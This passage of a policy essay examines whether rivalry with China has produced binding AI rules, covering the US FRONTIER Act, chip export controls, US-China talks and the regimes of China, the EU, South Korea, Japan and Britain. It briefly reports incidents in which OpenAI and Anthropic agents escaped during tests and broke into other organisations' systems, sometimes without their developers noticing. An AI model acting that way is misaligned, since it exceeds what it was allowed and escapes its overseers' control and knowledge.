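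The incidents involved American systems escaping from American companies, so they are a domestic cause. Rivalry with China could have contributed by making the companies hurry, but competition among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would have hurried them anyway. Another of the new bills concerns monitoring AI systems that help build their successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. It is not a response to China or to the intrusions.

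### Why companies want a federal law

Technology companies had their own reason to want Congress to act. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

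AI companies' wish for a single rulebook gave supporters of safety rules something to trade. In 1957 Senator Anderson got public hearings on nuclear reactors by attaching them to the insurance the industry needed. Trahan likewise offered AI companies a "single, clear national standard" and attached audits to it. On this account, the bargain depended largely on state laws, since without them the companies would have had little to gain from a federal one. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that state laws and greater public interest had made her more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier.

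Rivalry with China helps the companies' side of this bargain more than the public's. It lets people argue that a patchwork of laws will make the United States lose a race, which sounds more serious than an inconvenience to lawyers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would enforce

The bill sets three tiers of duties for developers. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it, and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly independent audit. A licensed private inspector would continuously assess each very large developer, defined as one with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, and could see its unredacted records at any time.

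The inspector has to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a judgment that is very open to argument. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could justify considerable risk, and one that expects its model to keep America ahead of China might try to count that as a benefit too.

If an inspector found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew the final order with new evidence. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be a crime. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

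Nothing else in the bill would keep a finished model off the market. The audits and reports take staff time, but a company could keep developing models while it complied. So the bill threatens America's position much less than Trump's phrase "a deep second position" suggests. A 90-day suspension would be expensive for the company, and would use up more than a third of an eight-month lead if no other American company were ahead of the Chinese, but the other leading American developers could continue their work.

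The bill meets the definition of a binding commitment and deals with part of the commitment problem. State attorneys general could sue for the ordinary fines, so a president who lost interest in safety could not single-handedly stop enforcement. One continuous violation could cost $365 million over a year, about 7 per cent of revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. But the Secretary of Commerce, who serves the president, would hold the power to suspend a model and would appoint the official who licenses inspectors. A reluctant administration could therefore lawfully choose to do very little about a dangerous model. The bill would also make suspension orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, which would leave them less room to pressure companies with informal threats.

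Advocacy groups, including ARI in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), wanted more from the bill. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

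### The November revision and the new Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. After Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the election, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill on 19 November. It changed the limit on state law to floor preemption, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

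This is a better bill for the public, because stronger state rules would still protect people in those states if a future Congress weakened the federal ones. But it also takes away most of what the industry stood to gain, because with a floor, a company might still face fifty sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast notes that nobody has settled who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Companies and states could argue over that in court for years.

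Democrats can pass a bill in the House alone. In the Senate they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes there and about 290 in the House. Trump's condition about China could therefore decide what becomes law, whatever its merits. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March outline. But that outline asks for preemption, and Trahan has just given up most of the preemption in her proposal.

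Democrats also disagree among themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, while others would be content with audits and incident reports. Some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled one out in October. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Trahan will have to reintroduce it, with or without a Republican co-sponsor.

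## Which binding rules has the AI rivalry itself produced?

The US government began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four years later, Congress still had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, but the chip rules had grown longer and stricter. This suggests that rivalry produces enforceable security rules more readily than safety rules.

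It is unusually easy to show that rivalry caused these rules. They name the countries they target and would have no purpose without a rival. Domestic interests mostly opposed them, because the companies that must obey them lose sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, said its 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy and to make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

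### How the chip controls bind

A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau, which can refuse it or attach conditions. The Bureau also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that cannot receive specified American goods without a licence. The controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States, so a Malaysian company that resells one to a Chinese buyer can break American law.

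Under the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, anyone who wilfully breaks export controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. California's AI safety law also allows fines of up to $1 million, but not prison sentences. Prosecutors use the export law. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

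The first rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 the Bureau tightened its limits to cover them. In December 2024 the Bureau tightened the rules again and added 140 names to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

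President Trump revoked President Biden's safety reporting requirement for frontier developers on his first day back in office but kept most of Biden's chip controls. This is about as fair a comparison between a safety rule and a security rule as the American record offers, since Biden made both under existing laws and Trump reviewed both.

But not all security rules lasted. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

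### The H200 reversal

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a share of the revenue going to the government. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for this. Congress did not have to vote, because the law leaves licensing decisions to the administration.

Lau and colleagues describe licensing records that a Republican House committee chairman released in November 2026. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of these chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China, so the approvals may have had little practical effect.

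The reversal doesn't prove that profit mattered more than security. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump defended the sale of "older chips", arguing that China would otherwise make its own. If he is right, a ban mainly helps Chinese chipmakers. But that was equally true in 2022, and the differences by 2025 were the president and Huang's access to him.

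Enforcement was uneven too. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, during a scandal over Huang's admitted affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspected the executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which China's foreign ministry called groundless. Huang resigned on 12 November and got his job back on the day of the listing, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board.

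Like China's safety rules, the American chip controls bind companies much more firmly than they bind the government.

### Chips for rent

The 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not expressly cover a Chinese company renting time on chips in a country such as Malaysia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

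The Bureau addressed this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is strict given that the department had approved the direct sale of nearly 880,000 chips.

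Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if a data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, that counts as a warning sign the exporter has to resolve before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

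The Bureau claims that the 2023 wording already prohibited these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements significant but contestable. If the Bureau is right, the government left a large part of its rule unenforced for three years.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. KJZZ describes a cabinet divided between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favoured chip sales, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was more hawkish. So how strict the controls are depends partly on which officials have the president's attention.

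### Can Congress bind the president?

Members of Congress have tried to put limits on chip sales into a statute, which a president could not relax by granting licences. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to add his GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. It would have let American buyers purchase AI chips before Chinese buyers could. Nvidia led a lobbying effort against it with White House support, and Congress left it out. The defence act did include new limits on American investment in Chinese AI.

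In 2026 supporters tried again with three bills, which Eastland describes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI OVERWATCH Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation newer than the H200. It would also try to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track exported advanced chips. The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, including by foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, after a period of negotiation with allies.

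On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to enter the final defence package. Congress had not yet passed that package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

The bills had already lost some force. Lau and colleagues describe a revised AI OVERWATCH Act with a permanent ban, and an earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped ASML's staff from servicing some machines in China, which the current version would allow with American permission. But the main ban would still bind a president more than the original AI OVERWATCH Act, which would have given Congress 30 days' notice of some licences and let it block them by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A president can veto such a resolution, so he would usually have prevailed.

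The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the original version of the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. Despite that support and an obvious foreign rival, the bill waited almost a year, and it advanced after a scandal had weakened Nvidia, the main company lobbying against it. Rivalry seems to make security rules easier to pass than safety rules such as the FRONTIER Act, but Congress has been slow with both. Most of the difference so far comes from the executive branch, which already had legal power to control exports and could use it against foreign buyers, who have no vote.

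### China's export controls

China has its own export controls on materials the United States needs. On 3 December 2024, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, almost certainly in response to the American additions to the Entity List the day before. China suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce, and the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China also controls exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and has eased some of those controls under the truce. When the United States issued its rule on rented computing, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

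Chinese exporters have to obey these rules, but Beijing can suspend them in exchange for concessions. A government that wants to trade a rule away has to keep it easy to withdraw, which makes the rule a poor commitment. Washington can treat its chip controls the same way.

### Do any of these rules protect the public?

Most security rules control who can use AI without changing the technology itself. The suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 is another example, since it did not make the models any safer for the users who kept access.

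Of the rules the rivalry has produced, the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights came closest to protecting the public. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, and protecting weights from China would also help to keep them from criminals. But the government never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed the control on weights while adding new controls on chips.

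Biden's reporting requirement also served both purposes, because developers had to report on their safety tests and on how they protected their model weights. Since it ended, the federal government has had no general power to make a frontier developer test a model for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Export controls do not fill this gap. The November rule makes exporters ask who owns a data centre's customers, but it does not cover an American criminal who rents the same chips.

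Chip controls might still make the public safer indirectly. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead leaves more room for safety, and export controls are meant to increase the lead. But if the controls also increase enmity, they may add no room for safety. For example, if the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the room for safety stays at 0.4. Even with more room, the leader must choose to use it, and Washington had mostly not done so by December 2026.

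### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they published separate accounts of the agreement. According to the American account, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would next meet by November, and both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and did not mention the term "super intelligence".

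The more important part is nearly identical in both texts. The dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither text obliges a government to reduce a risk. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents the incident channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow was more specific, listing the kinds of nuclear incident that required a warning. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

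Bessent had more ambitious plans for the next meeting, saying on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented computing took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quoted Xi's call for both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but did not mention testing.

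The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but gave no details. Rules that bound both countries would meet his earlier condition that guardrails must not put the United States behind China. He also had domestic reasons to sound reassuring, since his party had just lost Congress and technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. In Shenzhen he had still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster.

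VOA also reports that Bessent told CNBC of another understanding, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. Neither government included it in a written statement, and Bessent's account is the only public evidence of it. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement. The new understanding would cover far more decisions.

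| Measure | Place on the scale | Who can enforce it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls since 2022 | Regulation under a statute with a record of enforcement | Commerce Department, prosecutors and courts | The administration changes the rules or grants licences |
| US rule on rented computing | Regulation, too new to have a record | The same | The same |
| Chip provisions in the defence bill | None until Congress passes them | Nobody yet | Congress drops them |
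| China's ban on mineral exports | Regulation, suspended in November 2025 | Chinese authorities, over exporters | Beijing suspends or repeals it |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Voluntary pledge | Nobody | Either government stops taking part |
| "Joint guardrails" | Speech | Nobody | Either leader changes his mind |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Speech, reported second-hand | Nobody | Either government ignores it |

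A promise that no court can enforce may still last if each side can see whether the other is keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's nuclear tests in the air, which helped their test ban last. An outsider can't easily tell whether an officer or a computer program chose a target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. Waiting for a human takes time, so each side would have a reason to break the promise and little chance of being caught.

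## Have China, the European Union and other powers bound themselves under the same pressure?

A Chinese company needs official approval before it releases a chatbot to the public. The European Union can fine an American company for failing to control the risks of its models. Britain tests some of the world's most advanced models, but no British law requires their makers to cooperate. Politicians in all these places worry about falling behind in AI, so that worry alone cannot explain why their rules differ so much.

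### What binds Chinese companies

China's AI rules grew out of its control of the internet. At the end of 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, and three other agencies issued rules on the algorithms that choose which posts and videos people see. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion had to assess the algorithms' safety themselves and file details of them with the CAC. Rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April the CAC published draft rules on generative AI in general, and in July it and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures.

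Under the Interim Measures, a company must file its algorithm and complete a security assessment before it launches a generative AI service that could shape public opinion. A technical standard from 2024 explains what the company should test and lists the risks, beginning with incitement to overthrow the state. The company should keep at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model and get acceptable answers to 90 per cent of those. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of ordinary ones.

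*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) describes China as the only country that required a licence to launch AI services. It also shows how much the agencies removed from the draft rules in three months.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Not clearly exempt | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
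| Accuracy of answers and training data | The provider must ensure it | The provider must take appropriate steps |
| A model that produces illegal content | Retrain it within three months | No deadline |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No general ban |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | A warning or limited functions may be enough |

The final measures also dropped the draft's fines of up to 100,000 yuan, though regulators can still suspend a service and impose penalties under older laws. Regulators approved the first 11 companies two weeks after the measures took effect, and had approved more than 40 models and applications by January 2024. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office of the CAC.

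Zhang wrote that nobody had yet used these rules to hold a Chinese AI company responsible for infringing anyone's rights. In February 2024, however, the Interim Measures helped an outsider win a case. A court in Guangzhou cited them when it ordered an AI service to pay only 10,000 yuan for generating pictures of the Japanese character Ultraman.

Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden mark in the file. Online platforms must check for the hidden mark. The EU's equivalent rules began to apply almost a year later. China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also covers AI. It supports basic research and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. It is the only one of these Chinese measures that the legislature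 passed, but its AI provisions mostly assign tasks to the state and give developers no specific new duty.

The newest rules, described in a University of Cologne blog, cover AI companions and other services that offer sustained emotional interaction. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026. Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence on a machine as a risk in itself. An earlier draft would have made providers remind people to take a break after two hours and have a human take over if a user threatened suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents because of them. The rules evidently had some force, since two of China's largest technology companies were withdrawing products in response.

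### What China has not enacted

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in 2023. Its 2026 plan promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation", but none of the 14 bills it listed for submission to the legislature was about AI (National Law Review, *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026). That March, the legislature promised only more research on the subject (Cao and Jiang, *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*, 2026). On 3 November, an official from the state planning agency again said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive law (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026).

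Three days later the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption and on Antarctica, but none on AI. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) adds that the committee ratified an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. Membership alone does not oblige Chinese developers to do anything.

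Rivalry probably helped produce China's international proposals. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for developing countries in October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls. Zhang thinks China may have wanted to rally support against the controls. The initiative was easy for foreigners to see but is not binding.

China also has no binding duty on catastrophic risk like those in California and the EU. Under the 2024 standard, companies should watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but the standard includes no tests for these behaviors. A government framework published in September 2025 covers loss of control over AI, but it is also only guidance.

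Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is therefore wrong about services for the public, which face closer checks before launch in China than in the United States. The claim is closer to the truth about the frontier model risks that worry people most, because a Chinese laboratory can train a model and use it internally without telling the CAC how it could be misused. But US federal law doesn't require laboratories to report this either, and the lack of a Chinese requirement is a poor reason for Washington not to introduce one.

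Chinese officials and companies seem aware of the dangers. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 policy and company documents from the United States and China. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked.

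### Control, stability or competition?

Zhang attributes the mild rules to Beijing's use of law to tell companies and officials what it wants. A crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off their value, and the CAC's strict draft made investors nervous again. When the agencies published a softer version, investors could infer that officials who wanted growth had prevailed over those who wanted control. Local governments and courts also follow such signals. In November 2023, for example, a Beijing court granted copyright in a picture that a man had made with AI, and the judge said this would encourage people to use the technology.

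Zhang expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, at the risk of accidents later. She also argues that American export controls on chips made Beijing less willing to impose strict rules. If so, the controls may have made Chinese AI less safe, which is the opposite of what the claim about rivalry predicts.

The dates only partly support her. The CAC published its strict draft six months after Washington introduced the controls, so the controls had not stopped it from proposing strict rules. By the summer the Chinese economy was also in trouble, with youth unemployment above 20 per cent. The government badly needed jobs and investment, and might have softened the draft even without a foreign rival. It also had money at stake, since it invests in AI companies and buys their products.

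Competition explains even less about what the rules cover. Chinese regulators began requiring security assessments for new online news services in 2017. They were already worried about algorithms in April 2018, when they had the news app Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores over its content and made its owner, ByteDance, add more human oversight. When the agencies relaxed the generative AI draft, they dropped the guarantee that answers were true but kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

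Enforcement against individuals also fits a concern with control. People's Daily Online reports that police detained a man in Jiangsu province for using AI to spread a false story that two officials had been punished. A Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison over an app that produced obscene content, one to four years and the other to 18 months, and they appealed.

The rules on companion chatbots are harder to explain this way, because a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot hardly threatens the Communist Party. Zhang wrote in 2024 that harms such as job losses, discrimination and lost privacy had not yet become serious threats to social stability. By 2026 regulators were evidently willing to act on a social harm before it reached that point. Perhaps they wanted to protect people. Restricting companions also does little to weaken China in its contest with the United States, because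 that contest depends much more on coding, science and military uses.

Xi has asked for both speed and control. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that in January 2026 he told officials that AI was as important as the steam engine but must not "spiral out of control". The evidence suggests that China chose what to regulate first in order to keep political control, and relented where it needed growth, a need that came partly from the rivalry. Zhang also points out that many of the measures are only interim, which makes them weak commitments.

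### The European Union's duties on frontier developers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds developers more firmly on catastrophic risk than any national law in China or the United States. It covers any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market. Since 2 August 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, every provider has had to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

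Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the EU, evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The risks include chemical and biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

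For the first year nobody could fine a company for breaking these duties. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, far above California's maximum for a single violation. In an extreme case the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

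The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and modelled it on EU product safety laws, so fear of China or the United States is not its obvious origin. Negotiators added the duties on general-purpose models later. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Competition had given the three governments a reason to weaken the law, but the European Parliament insisted on binding rules and mostly got them.

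### Enforcement after the intrusions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that some requests covered how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies can face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

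On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The duty to report incidents is of limited use if developers do not notice them.

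The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, it had only sent requests for information. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission will probably answer that developers must also assess the risks that arise during development. The Act will have penalties but no record of enforcement against frontier developers until the Commission fines one or a court decides the point.

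The Commission also depends on companies for expertise and access. By May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to the company's Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to one of its models. The Commission's legal position is stronger now, and it is building its own secure testing environments. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies from OpenAI to DeepSeek, which does not seem like many.

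### From the Draghi report to the delay

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness that the European Commission had requested. He warned that about 70 per cent of important AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. According to Heise's *Draghi competition report*, he praised the ambition of EU rules on privacy and AI but thought their complexity and overlaps could hold back European companies. He also wanted better computing infrastructure and networks (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

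European leaders quickly took up the part about regulation. In November 2024 they called for a "simplification revolution", and from February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages of amendments, called omnibuses, on subjects from farming to defence. In September 2025 Draghi said the EU should pause its AI rules while it studied their drawbacks, and called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty", according to Kroet and Genovese (2025). SGH Warsaw School of Economics (2025) attributed the Commission's openness to a pause to heavy industry lobbying and fear of falling behind the United States and China.

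The Commission proposed the AI omnibus in November 2025, and it became law in July 2026, days before the rules on high-risk systems would have begun to apply. It delayed the rules for AI used in areas such as hiring, education and border control by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys to 2 August 2028. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), presents the change, which it traces to Draghi's report, as a step towards a more competitive Europe.

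The omnibus's sponsors cited competition, but so did the sponsors of the other omnibuses, including those on farming and chemicals. The delay also had a practical reason, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The European Commission said the new dates would give time to finish them. The unfinished standards would have justified some delay even if no other country had been developing AI, but they do not explain why the law also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope.

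The omnibus left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. Those duties fall largely on American companies, while many of the businesses that got more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems are European. This looks more like the result of ordinary lobbying by domestic industry, for which the AI race was a good argument, than of fear of losing that race. If fear had driven the change, the frontier developers would have been the obvious companies to relieve.

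The same law added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Parliament had demanded the ban, and Michael McNamara, one of its negotiators, calls it a key part of the Parliament's mandate in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into X after sexual images made with its Grok tool spread on the platform. Public anger about a particular harm produced a new prohibition, much as it had with the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States, while EU lawmakers were delaying other rules on competitiveness grounds.

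### Pressure from Washington

Abiri describes how the Trump administration pressed allies to deregulate too and threatened to leave international AI agreements. In August 2025 Trump also threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Europe therefore faces pressure from its American ally to weaken its rules, as well as competition from China.

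This pressure does not seem to have determined the Commission's actions. It began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on schedule, and in July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a separate law on competition in digital markets. But Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase tension with Washington, and the Commission may still accept promises instead of imposing fines.

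### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The Act is legally binding, but the highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a large developer, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The Act also commits the state to promote the industry, and politicians presented it as part of a plan to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI countries. The science ministry is responsible for both promotion and safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission once was for American reactors.

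Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 imposes no penalties. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the state can investigate harmful uses of AI, give advice and publish its findings. The government worried that Japanese people and businesses were slow to adopt AI, and it wanted to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use it. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply. Japanese companies often follow official guidance that they could legally ignore, so the Act may achieve more than its text suggests. But although it is a statute, it does not meet the definition of a binding commitment.

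Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government repeated the promise that July in the King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, but never introduced the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no such bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law and a single regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute has better access to American models than many regulators do. In May it was the only public body in Europe that had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly, according to The Decoder. Anthropic can withdraw that access, and Britain may fear that a strict law would encourage it to do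 so.

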